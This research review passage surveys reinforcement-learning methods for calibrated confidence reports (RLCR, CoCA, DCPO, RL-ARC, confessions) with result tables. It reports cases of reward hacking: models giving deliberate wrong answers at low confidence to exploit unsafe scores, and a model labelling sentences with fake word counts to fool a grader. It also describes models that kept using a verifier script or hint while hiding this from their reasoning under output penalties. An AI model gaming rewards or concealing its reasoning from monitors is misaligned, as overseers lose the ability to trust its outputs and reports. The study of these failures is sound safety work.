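Safe rewards still differ in which reporting errors they penalize more. With p = 0.6, the RLCR penalty is 0.04 for a report of either 80% or 40%. The hybrid penalty is about 0.08 for 80% and 0.04 for 40%, so a model that can't find the exact value scores better by erring low than by erring high. This may suit uses where overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues constructed safe rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence and found that the trained models tended to show the corresponding bias.

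RLCR also gives only a weak incentive to improve on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under a plain correctness reward. Going from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875, which is more than the plain reward adds. A smaller Brier weight strengthens the incentive on hard questions but weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. At w = 0.1, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by only 0.004.

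### Whether models exploit an unsafe reward

An unsafe formula gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly, but the model doesn't always learn to exploit it during training. Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version of RLCR on a task designed to make exploitation easy. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. If it was very unsure, the prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with 0% confidence.

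The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave −1 on nearly every question. Its accuracy was 0%, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00. The model trained with ordinary RLCR kept making real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Both outcomes match the calculation, since good predictions on this task are usually well below the 65% mark.

On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score did no such damage. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate errors and suggest that exploitation depends on the data and model size. The prompt probably matters too, because the toy task's prompt suggested the exploit, while a model answering HotpotQA questions would have to find it by chance.

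Tan and colleagues trained models on practical datasets of factual questions and mathematics, with both safe and unsafe rewards, and some models did exploit the unsafe ones. These models gave wrong answers with low confidence to some questions while still making real attempts at others. Models trained with the safe rewards were resistant to this. Such selective failure is harder to notice than a total collapse, because accuracy falls only partly and the calibration figures may look good. One good run with an unsafe formula is therefore weak evidence that it will be harmless on other data, and a safe alternative requires nothing extra.

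### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, in equal proportions. The model therefore met many questions on which it had good reason to be unsure. It wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and then its confidence. Damani and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two other models:

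| Model | Test data | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Other datasets | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
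| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other datasets | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Calibration improved in every comparison, and accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than one percentage point. AUROC rose too, which means the models' reported confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Lowering every report by the same amount would not have had that effect. The size of the improvement varied a lot. The ECE of 0.03 is the best in the table, but the newer Qwen3-8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on the dataset it had trained on.

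On unfamiliar data, an ECE of about 0.2 is still too high for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model's confidence in different answers can also be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Only one of the answers could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets.

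The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets. A plain RLVR model with the analysis had an ECE of 0.34 and 0.39. The analysis helps, but only asking a model to think about its uncertainty will improve calibration much less than also training it on the confidence it reports.

In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, and almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). On five other datasets, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR, but its accuracy was slightly lower (50.9% against 52.5%). Later comparisons also found some loss of accuracy with RLCR.

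In one variant of the mathematics run, wrong answers could look like the result of a bad incentive but mostly had another cause. Damani and colleagues trained this variant on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before RLCR. On the five other datasets, its ECE was only 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to insert arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from an answer format the model had learned on mathematics.

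### When training doesn't follow the formula

Theorems about scoring rules describe the policy with the highest expected reward, which training may not reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that RLCR's guarantee assumes the true data distribution and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. With limited data, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar questions, RLCR provides the right incentive but doesn't ensure calibrated reports.

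The update rule can even reverse the incentive. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, for example, favours overconfident forecasts. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec first measured the effect on synthetic data with 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with a known chance of "yes". With standard GRPO, a minimal model learned to forecast 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

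Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. ECE was 0.292 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other algorithms that don't use this division, PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, had ECEs of 0.038 and 0.040. All these runs used the logarithmic score. For the Brier score, they calculated the advantages and found the same bias, but didn't train a model.

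These results concern forecasts in which every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. When a model instead reports confidence in its own answers, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales all the advantages for that question by the same number, which mainly changes how much the question counts in training.

The bias can return when a model answers a question consistently. Suppose it gives the same answer in all eight responses, is right on 80% of such questions and can't tell which ones it gets right. The eight responses to each question are then all right or all wrong, so the earlier example of 80% and 90% forecasts applies, and training pushes the model towards forecasting 90%.

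Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained their models, so their results apply to the RLCR formula combined with a modified form of GRPO. A developer who uses the same formula with standard GRPO is using a different method.

### Adding the model's confidence in its reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by asking the model for two confidence scores, q for its answer and r for the reasoning behind it. It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty of 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right or 0.15r² if it is wrong. The penalty is meant to make the model confident in an answer only when it also trusts the steps that led to it.

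With these extra terms, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is no longer exactly the true probability p. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives, for p = 0.5, a best answer confidence of about 0.47 and a best reasoning confidence of about 0.34. The best answer confidence is below p, but never by more than 0.03. Expected reward still rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

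The reasoning confidence is harder to interpret because the reward measures whether the answer is right but not whether the reasoning is sound. With p = 0.5, the model should report 0.34 even if its reasoning is flawless and the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question. Lee and Lee found that reasoning confidence became better calibrated after training, but they used another language model to judge the reasoning by whether it supported the correct answer, so reasoning that leads to a wrong answer will usually count as wrong.

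In their main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks and six others:

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

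RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost and had a lower ECE. On the other benchmarks its AUROC was the same as RLCR's, so for this model the second number didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. But with Qwen3-8B, AUROC on those benchmarks rose from 0.66 to 0.69, and ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

RL-ARC's advantage on mathematics is less secure than it looks from the averages. On the two largest mathematics benchmarks, RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than RL-ARC (0.03 against 0.06 on Big-Math, and 0.24 against 0.25 on GSM8K). RL-ARC's better average must therefore come from the other four benchmarks, three of which have 40 questions or fewer.

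The GSM8K result also shows that training on confidence can make a model underconfident, the opposite of the error from plain RLVR. The RLCR model was right on 90% of these school problems, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.10 of its ECE of 0.24, and the rest must be underconfidence. If nearly all of the 0.24 is underconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 66%, which is also its accuracy on Big-Math, the source of its training problems. The model may have partly learned its usual success rate on the training set and applied it to easier questions. Plain RLVR, which gave uniformly high confidence, had an ECE of only 0.10 on GSM8K.

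Lee and Lee tested how much of RL-ARC's improvement came from matching confidence to individual answers by shuffling the stated numbers among the answers. Shuffling keeps the overall level and spread of confidence but removes any link with particular answers. On mathematics, ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the gain over RLCR came from a better overall level and spread of confidence. On the other benchmarks, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so most of the gain depended on which answer received which number.

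They also tried each extra penalty separately. With only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on the other benchmarks was 0.15, slightly better than with both. This is surprising because that penalty doesn't include the answer confidence. The model's best strategy under it is to always report a reasoning confidence of 0 and leave the answer confidence at p. Pressure to lower the reasoning confidence may have lowered the answer confidence too. That would reduce ECE when a model is overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar questions, but increase it when a model is underconfident.

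### Answers that claim less

All these results come from questions with short answers that a program or a judge can mark right or wrong. In open-ended writing, the model can also raise p by claiming less. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and a 99% chance that it opened in the nineteenth century. If the grader accepts any true statement, RLCR gives an expected reward of 0.36 for the year and 0.98 for the century. The reward favours the less useful answer, even though the model can give either answer sincerely and report its confidence honestly.

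Under the theorem, the reward favours the answer most likely to be right, which is usually a vaguer one. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding. HotpotQA and the mathematics benchmarks prevent it because they accept only specific answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't cover open-ended questions, summaries or dialogue, where correctness can be ambiguous.

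Scoring each sentence separately doesn't remove the problem. Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to every sentence of a longer text, then gives that confidence a logarithmic score based on whether the sentence is judged true. If that score is the only reward, the model does best by writing sentences it is certain are true or certain are false. It could fill the text with truisms, or with plain falsehoods reported at 0%.

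One possible remedy is to give more informative answers a higher reward. Let v be the value of a correct answer, such as 1 for the year and 0.2 for the century. Multiplying the whole RLCR reward by v makes the expected reward vp², which is 0.36 for the year and about 0.20 for the century. For any fixed v, the true probability is still the best report. Multiplying only the correctness reward by v would reopen the earlier loophole, because the Brier penalty would be too heavy for low-value answers. With v = 0.2, a deliberate error would earn more on average than any sincere answer with p below 0.8. Even when v multiplies the whole reward, the developer needs a reliable way to assign it, and a model trained on that judgement can learn to write answers that only look specific.

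## Giving the confidence and the answer separate rewards in one model

RLCR trains every token on the sum of the answer and confidence rewards. Two algorithms from 2026 instead use segmented rewards, which keep the two rewards separate within a single model. The model states its confidence before answering in Co-optimized Confidence and Answers (CoCA), by Li and colleagues, and after answering in Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), by Ma and colleagues.

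### How the two rewards reach different tokens

In CoCA, the model writes a number between two tags, then its reasoning and its answer. The trainer samples a group of responses to the same question, marks each answer right or wrong and calculates the group success rate, p̂. A response with stated confidence s then gets two rewards:

- for the answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong
- for the confidence, −(s − p̂)²

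The trainer calculates one GRPO advantage from the confidence reward and another from the answer reward. A token mask marks which tokens belong to each part of the output. The trainer applies the confidence advantage to the confidence tokens and the answer advantage to the reasoning and answer tokens.

Suppose six of eight responses are right, so p̂ is 0.75. Four responses report 70% and four report 90%, and in each set three are right and one is wrong. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a single summed reward:

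| Response | Summed reward, all tokens | Segmented, answer tokens | Segmented, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reports 70% | +0.60 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Right, reports 90% | +0.55 | +0.58 | −1 |
| Wrong, reports 70% | −1.71 | −1.73 | +1 |
| Wrong, reports 90% | −1.75 | −1.73 | −1 |

The better report is 70%, because it is closer to 75%. Under the summed reward, training reinforces the 90% in right responses and discourages the 70% in the wrong one. The summed reward still favours 70% across the group, but the average advantages are only +0.02 for 70% and −0.02 for 90%, compared with +1 and −1 under segmented rewards. The summed reward's push towards 70% is about 40 times weaker, and the much larger differences between right and wrong answers obscure it.

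When all eight responses are right, a summed reward causes the opposite problem. The rewards then differ only because of the confidence, and GRPO enlarges even small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning that happened to accompany the better confidence number. With segmented rewards, the answer advantages are all zero, so only the confidence tokens get a training signal.

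Segmented rewards also place fewer restrictions on the reward formula. RLCR needs a score and a weight under which a deliberately wrong answer never increases the total reward. With segmented rewards, the confidence score is not part of the answer tokens' reward, so it does not directly encourage wrong answers. Segmenting also preserves the full incentive to improve on hard questions, which RLCR weakens.

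Using the group success rate as the target nearly removes the overconfidence that GRPO's normalisation can cause. In the earlier example, where responses forecast either 80% or 90% for an event with an 80% chance, the 90% forecast had an average advantage of +0.6. Suppose instead that a model has an 80% chance of being right on a question, and that it gives eight independent responses, four reporting 80% and four reporting 90%. The group success rate is closer to 90% than to 80% if at least seven responses are right, which happens 50.3% of the time, so reporting 90% has an average advantage of less than +0.01. The bias returns if the responses tend to be all right or all wrong together.

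DCPO uses the same reward for the answer but a different target for the confidence. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number q. The target mixes the group success rate with the response's own outcome R, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

T = λp̂ + (1 − λ)R.

The confidence reward is −|q − T|, where q is the model's stated confidence and T is the target. Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which makes the target the average of the group success rate and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the group success rate is 0.75, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. They also subtract 1 when a response breaks the required format. The share of malformed responses fell from 1.6% at the start of training to about 0.2% within 40 steps.

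### Stating confidence before or after the answer

In CoCA, the model states its confidence before it writes a solution, so it can estimate its chance of success on the question but can't report that a particular solution went wrong. The group success rate is a natural target because it is the same for every response to a question.

Stating the confidence early takes little computation. On mathematics, Li and colleagues obtained a confidence after about 10 tokens with CoCA and after about 840 with RLCR. A developer could use the early confidence to send a question to a stronger model before the first model starts to answer it.

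A confidence score stated after the answer can reflect evidence from the solution, such as a failed check or a step that doesn't follow. This may be why RLCR separated right from wrong answers better than CoCA on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73. CoCA did slightly better on code (0.74 against 0.67) and factual questions (0.70 against 0.67). The two methods also differ in their targets and in whether they segment the reward, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of stating confidence before or after the answer.

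The order also determines which part can influence the other. In DCPO, the model gives its confidence after the answer, so the number can't affect the answer, whereas in CoCA the model states the number first and can use it when answering. Li and colleagues' baselines suggest that stating confidence first can lower accuracy unless the model has trained that way. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only for accuracy got 69.0% of code problems right when it answered normally, but only 34.6% when it had to state its confidence first. Unfamiliarity with the format probably explains much of that drop, since the CoCA model, which had trained with it, reached 67.4%.

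*CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence both before and after its reasoning. The method scores the first confidence against the group success rate and the second against that response's own outcome, so each target suits what the model can know at that point. But it adds both scores to the correctness reward, so each response gets a single total reward.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues justify separate rewards with a proposition about gradients. Suppose each complete response y has a fixed confidence φ(y) between 0 and 1, and let R(y) be 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a given question, the model's average confidence C is the mean of φ over the responses it samples, and its accuracy J is the mean of R. The calibration objective is −ℓ(C, J), where the loss ℓ rises with C whenever C is above J.

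The proposition assumes that the model is overconfident, so C > J, and that right responses tend to have higher confidence, so Cov(R, φ) > 0. Ma and colleagues then derive

⟨∇J, ∇J_cal⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ) < 0,

where J_cal is the calibration objective. The left-hand side measures whether the two gradients point in similar directions, using a metric based on how an update changes the probabilities of responses. A negative value means that a small step to increase accuracy makes calibration worse. If every response has a fixed confidence, the model can lower its average confidence only by sampling its more confident responses less often, and those are the ones more likely to be right.

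The derivation treats the accuracy inside the loss as fixed, although the update changes it. Suppose the model samples a correct response with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong response with 70% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If training raises the probability of the correct response to 60%, average confidence rises to 82% and accuracy to 60%. The real gap shrinks to 22 points, but it appears to grow to 32 if the loss still uses the old accuracy of 50%.

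For a squared loss, letting the accuracy change as well gives

⟨∇J, ∇J_cal⟩ = 2(C − J)(Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)).

R is always 0 or 1 and φ lies between 0 and 1, so Cov(R, φ) can't exceed Var(R). For an overconfident model, the product is therefore never negative, and the conflict disappears. The proposition establishes a conflict only between raising accuracy and lowering confidence towards a fixed target, not between accuracy and calibration in general.

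The assumption that each response has a fixed confidence is also restrictive. A model that states its confidence after its answer can change the confidence without changing the answer, and DCPO relies on this. The weak, noisy signal in the eight-response example is a better reason to segment the reward than the gradient conflict is.

### Comparisons of segmented and summed rewards

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of problems, including AIME24:

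| Method | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 ECE | AIME24 AUROC | Average accuracy, five sets | Average ECE, five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate optimisation | not reported | not reported | not reported | 57.3% | 0.258 |

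RLCR's loss of 7.2 percentage points on AIME24 amounts to about two problems, because the set has only 30. Over all five sets, RLCR was only 0.9 points below GRPO. But RLCR also scored below GRPO in two other tests. With the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy on AIME24 was 41.6% for GRPO, 38.3% for RLCR and 43.3% for DCPO. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, it was 32.0%, 26.7% and 31.4% respectively. RLCR therefore probably does reduce accuracy in this set-up, although the original RLCR experiments on mathematics found almost no loss.

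DCPO's average ECE was only slightly better than RLCR's (0.128 against 0.139), so its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. Its apparent accuracy gain over GRPO depends on whether the prompt asks the GRPO model for a confidence number. When Ma and colleagues didn't ask for one, the GRPO model's accuracy was 42.5% on AIME24 and 60.4% on average. DCPO roughly matched those figures while also reporting a useful confidence number.

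The last row of the table is the most direct evidence for separate rewards. Without separate optimisation, DCPO's ECE doubled and its accuracy fell by 3.5 points. But RLCR also uses a summed reward and had an ECE of 0.139, so a summed reward can produce good calibration. The damage in this ablation may depend on DCPO's particular confidence reward, and RLCR's written analysis of uncertainty may also help its calibration.

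Li and colleagues ran a similar ablation of CoCA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on mathematics only, and got mixed results:

| Test data | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Segmented | 49.9% | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics | Summed | 52.8% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Code | Segmented | 77.5% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Code | Summed | 77.4% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | Segmented | 29.0% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
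| Factual questions | Summed | 29.2% | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The difference is clearest on code, where the confidence reported by the model trained with the summed reward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This would be expected if differences in correctness outweigh the confidence signal.

The summed reward's lead on mathematics comes almost entirely from two small sets, AIME24 and AIME25. On AIME25, the model trained with the summed reward solved 4 of 30 problems and the model trained with the segmented reward solved 1. That three-problem difference accounts for 2.5 points of the 2.9-point lead in average accuracy. The summed reward's lower ECE also comes from the AIME sets. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the segmented reward had a better ECE (0.06 against 0.12) and a better AUROC (0.86 against 0.73). On GSM8K the two had the same ECE, but the segmented reward had a better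 AUROC (0.66 against 0.50).

The average for factual questions also combines opposite results. The segmented reward led to better calibration on TriviaQA (0.22 against 0.33), but the summed reward did better on SimpleQA (0.15 against 0.22), where the models got only 2% to 4% of the answers right. In these tests, segmented rewards usually made the reported confidence more informative, but they didn't improve accuracy as they did in Ma and colleagues' ablation.

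### DCPO's absolute-error reward

The masks in DCPO apply the confidence reward to the right tokens, but the reward itself doesn't favour honest reports. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the group success rate is also 0.7, the target is 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of

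0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21.

The answer is right in 70% of cases, and the target is then 0.85. A report of 85% has no penalty in those cases and a penalty of 0.5 in the other 30%, so its expected penalty is 0.15. No other report has a lower expected penalty, because the expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the target, which is 0.85.

This example uses the paper's setting of λ = 0.5, but its groups have only eight responses, so the measured success rate varies around 0.7. If the responses are independent, this variation lowers the best report from 85% to about 81%, which is still 11 points too high.

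If the group success rate is precise and the model has no information about individual answers, its best report depends on its chance of being correct, p. The best report is (1 + p)/2 when p is above 0.5 and p/2 when it is below. The reward therefore encourages the model to overstate its confidence on easier questions and understate it on harder ones. A model with a 51% chance would do best to report about 76%, and one with a 49% chance about 25%. Ma and colleagues' proof that the best report equals the true chance doesn't apply here, because it assumes a strictly proper scoring rule and absolute error isn't one.

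This distortion comes from DCPO's penalty, not its mixed target. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the same kind of target for supervised training and proves that the question's true success rate is still the best report under any strictly proper score. With a squared penalty, the best report is the mean of the target, which in the example is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. DCPO would therefore give the right incentive in this case if it squared the difference.

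Even with a squared penalty, mixing distorts the reported confidence when the model knows something about its particular answer. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of attempts at a question but has checked this solution and is 95% sure of it. The best report is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 83%. Only a target based entirely on the response's own outcome makes 95% the best report, but that target is noisier.

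Given all this, one might expect the group success rate alone to work best with absolute error, since its median is close to p. Ma and colleagues found otherwise when they varied λ:

| λ (weight on the group success rate) | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

This is probably because the model states its confidence after the answer, so it often has more information about that answer than p provides. A target based only on the group gives a muddled solution and a clean one the same score, so the model isn't rewarded for telling them apart. Including the individual outcome adds that reward. DCPO's AUROC on AIME24 was 0.914 with the mixed target and 0.852 with the group target alone.

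On the separate test sets, the group target also seems to transfer poorly to harder problems. It had the lowest ECE of the three main variants on MATH-500, at 0.038, but its ECE rose to 0.330 on AIME24 and 0.433 on AIME25, mostly from overconfidence. The mixed target's ECE was 0.188 on AIME24 and 0.130 on AIME25. A model may learn roughly how often it succeeds on its training problems and still fail to recognise that a competition problem is much harder. Learning to recognise signs that a particular solution has gone wrong may transfer better.

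The distortion may also have improved the ECE. Absolute error rewards understatement when the chance of success is below 50%, as it is on most AIME problems, and this would offset a general tendency to overconfidence. If so, part of DCPO's good calibration comes from two errors cancelling out, and that part could disappear on other questions. Replacing the absolute error with a squared one, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

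With λ = 0, the confidence reward is an absolute-error penalty, which favours reporting 100% whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Ma and colleagues argue that an individual target gives noisier gradients than a group target, but their proof also implies that the average gradient points towards 100% in those cases.

### What a mask cannot stop

A mask controls which tokens a reward applies to, but not which confidence values the model samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that the training signal for a value is proportional to the probability of sampling it. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of responses in the three models it examined reported a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Low values therefore get little reinforcement at first, with or without a mask.

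A mask does not prevent spillover either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) studied this problem in models that write out their reasoning before a final output. Training penalised certain content in the output and never scored the reasoning, but the reasoning changed too. The experiments did not test confidence reports, so applying the result to them is an inference, but the mechanism is general enough to make it a reasonable one.

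Let z be the reasoning, y the output and r(y) a reward that depends only on the output. For a question x, the average update from ordinary policy-gradient training has two parts:

E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x, z)] + E[r(y) ∇log π(z | x)].

The second part makes reasoning more likely if it tends to lead to high-reward outputs. If reasoning that never mentions a forbidden topic is more often followed by an output that also avoids it, training reinforces that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. Their remedy, reward targeting, removes this part of the update for the output penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly train the reasoning tokens.

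The first part trains only the output tokens, but it changes weights that the model also uses to write its reasoning. A model that learns not to mention something in its output may therefore stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, an effect called parametric spillover. The remedy is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the output, which Drori and colleagues call "mind and face".

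They tested both remedies in three environments, averaging ten runs of each method. In one, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking script. They altered the correct answers at random, so that the model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer in the script. They penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in other runs, outputs in which a second language model judged that the model had mentioned reading the script. Under both penalties the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but it mentioned reading the script less often in its reasoning. Using the two remedies together removed this spillover entirely and kept the training reward high.

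In another environment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the fully expanded derivative in the output. The expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning as well. With both remedies, most of it came back at the same training reward. The model can factor the derivative without expanding it, so it wasn't necessarily hiding anything. But the penalty on the output had still changed how the model reasoned.

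The remedies were much less successful when Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor had given the correct answer. The correct answers were random, so the model needed the hint. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its output made it mention the hint much less often in its reasoning, although it kept using the hint. Each remedy alone preserved the mentions in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. Together they kept the mentions at about the level of a model trained without the penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as improving both monitoring and task performance over regular training, which fits the first two environments but not this one.

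An earlier version of the work, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), also gives reasons for caution about separate models. It penalised the word "detector" in the explanations that Qwen3-4B gave for its answers to logic puzzles. Using separate models sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely from run to run. All these tasks are artificial and make the penalised content easy to detect, so they show that spillover can happen but provide little evidence of how large it would be in ordinary training.

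In DCPO, the reasoning and answer correspond to z and the confidence number to y. Like reward targeting, its mask keeps the confidence reward away from the earlier tokens. But the same weights produce both parts, so DCPO has no protection against parametric spillover. For example, training the model to report low confidence on doubtful answers could also make its reasoning more hesitant or lead it to give up sooner. Conversely, the reward for right answers could make the model more assertive in general and raise the confidence it reports.

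Confidence may spill over less than the content in these experiments. A forbidden word can appear in both the reasoning and the output, so a model can satisfy the penalty by avoiding the word everywhere. A confidence number has less in common with the mathematics before it. However, the model reads its reasoning before reporting the number, so if training on answers makes the reasoning sound more certain, the number may rise too.

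*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence about confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with DCPO and compared both with ordinary GRPO. In the GRPO setup, a separate small network estimated the confidence and had no effect on the language model. Across five mathematics sets, accuracy was 9.9 percentage points lower with RLCR than with GRPO, and 5.0 points lower with DCPO. RLCR and DCPO also lost accuracy as their confidence reports improved.

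This order fits the two kinds of spillover. RLCR, which applies the confidence reward to the whole response, lost the most accuracy. DCPO lost about half as much, and its mask blocks the conditional route but leaves the parametric one open. DCPO's loss contradicts Ma and colleagues' finding that it matches GRPO, even though both teams used the same model, training data and test sets. Ni and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, as Ma and colleagues were when they tested RLCR.

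Some of the five-point loss may come from asking the model to state its confidence. When Ni and colleagues asked the finished GRPO model to do so, its accuracy on AIME24 was 43.0%, compared with 47.3% without the request. To measure spillover from the confidence reward, a developer could train a model with DCPO twice using the same prompt and format, once as usual and once with the confidence reward set to zero. The mask keeps this reward off the answer tokens, so any consistent difference in accuracy between the two runs would be spillover.

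## Adding a second report that is rewarded only for honesty

With segmented rewards, the answer and the confidence number are still part of one response. A developer can separate them further by letting the model finish its answer and then asking for a second output that reports on the first. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced one such method, which trains a model to confess its failures, shortcuts and uncertainties. The trainer rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses doesn't affect the reward for its answer.

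### How a confession works

The model first answers a prompt as usual, and the trainer scores the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer and not the user, then asks for a report on that answer. The report contains:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have satisfied
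- an analysis of whether it satisfied each one
- a list of any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report on whether the list of objectives is complete, the analysis is accurate and all the uncertainties are included. The judge has no answer key and no access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer.

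*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model marked each sentence with the required number, such as "(12)", to make a grader believe the count was right. This is reward hacking, earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed the word-count requirement and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

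The uncertainty part of a confession is less precise than a confidence number. For the Suez Canal question, the model could write that it hesitated between 1869 and a nearby year. The judge would check whether the report mentioned this doubt, but no score would depend on whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The judge's criteria penalise missing uncertainties but include no obvious penalty for superfluous ones, so a model might get more reward by listing doubts it doesn't have.

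A developer who needs a probability could add one to the confession and score it against the outcome with a Brier penalty. The penalty would train only the confession tokens, so the developer wouldn't need the correctness term that RLCR adds.

### What the design separates

OpenAI's confessions method rewards the answer and the report separately. The model writes the report after the answer, and OpenAI applies the report's reward only to the report's tokens, as Ma and colleagues do in DCPO.

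The same weights produce both outputs, however, so training either one can still change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network, and switches the adapter off while the model answers, so training on the report can't affect the answers. But the adapter works on top of the model's own weights, so later training on answers could still change the reports.

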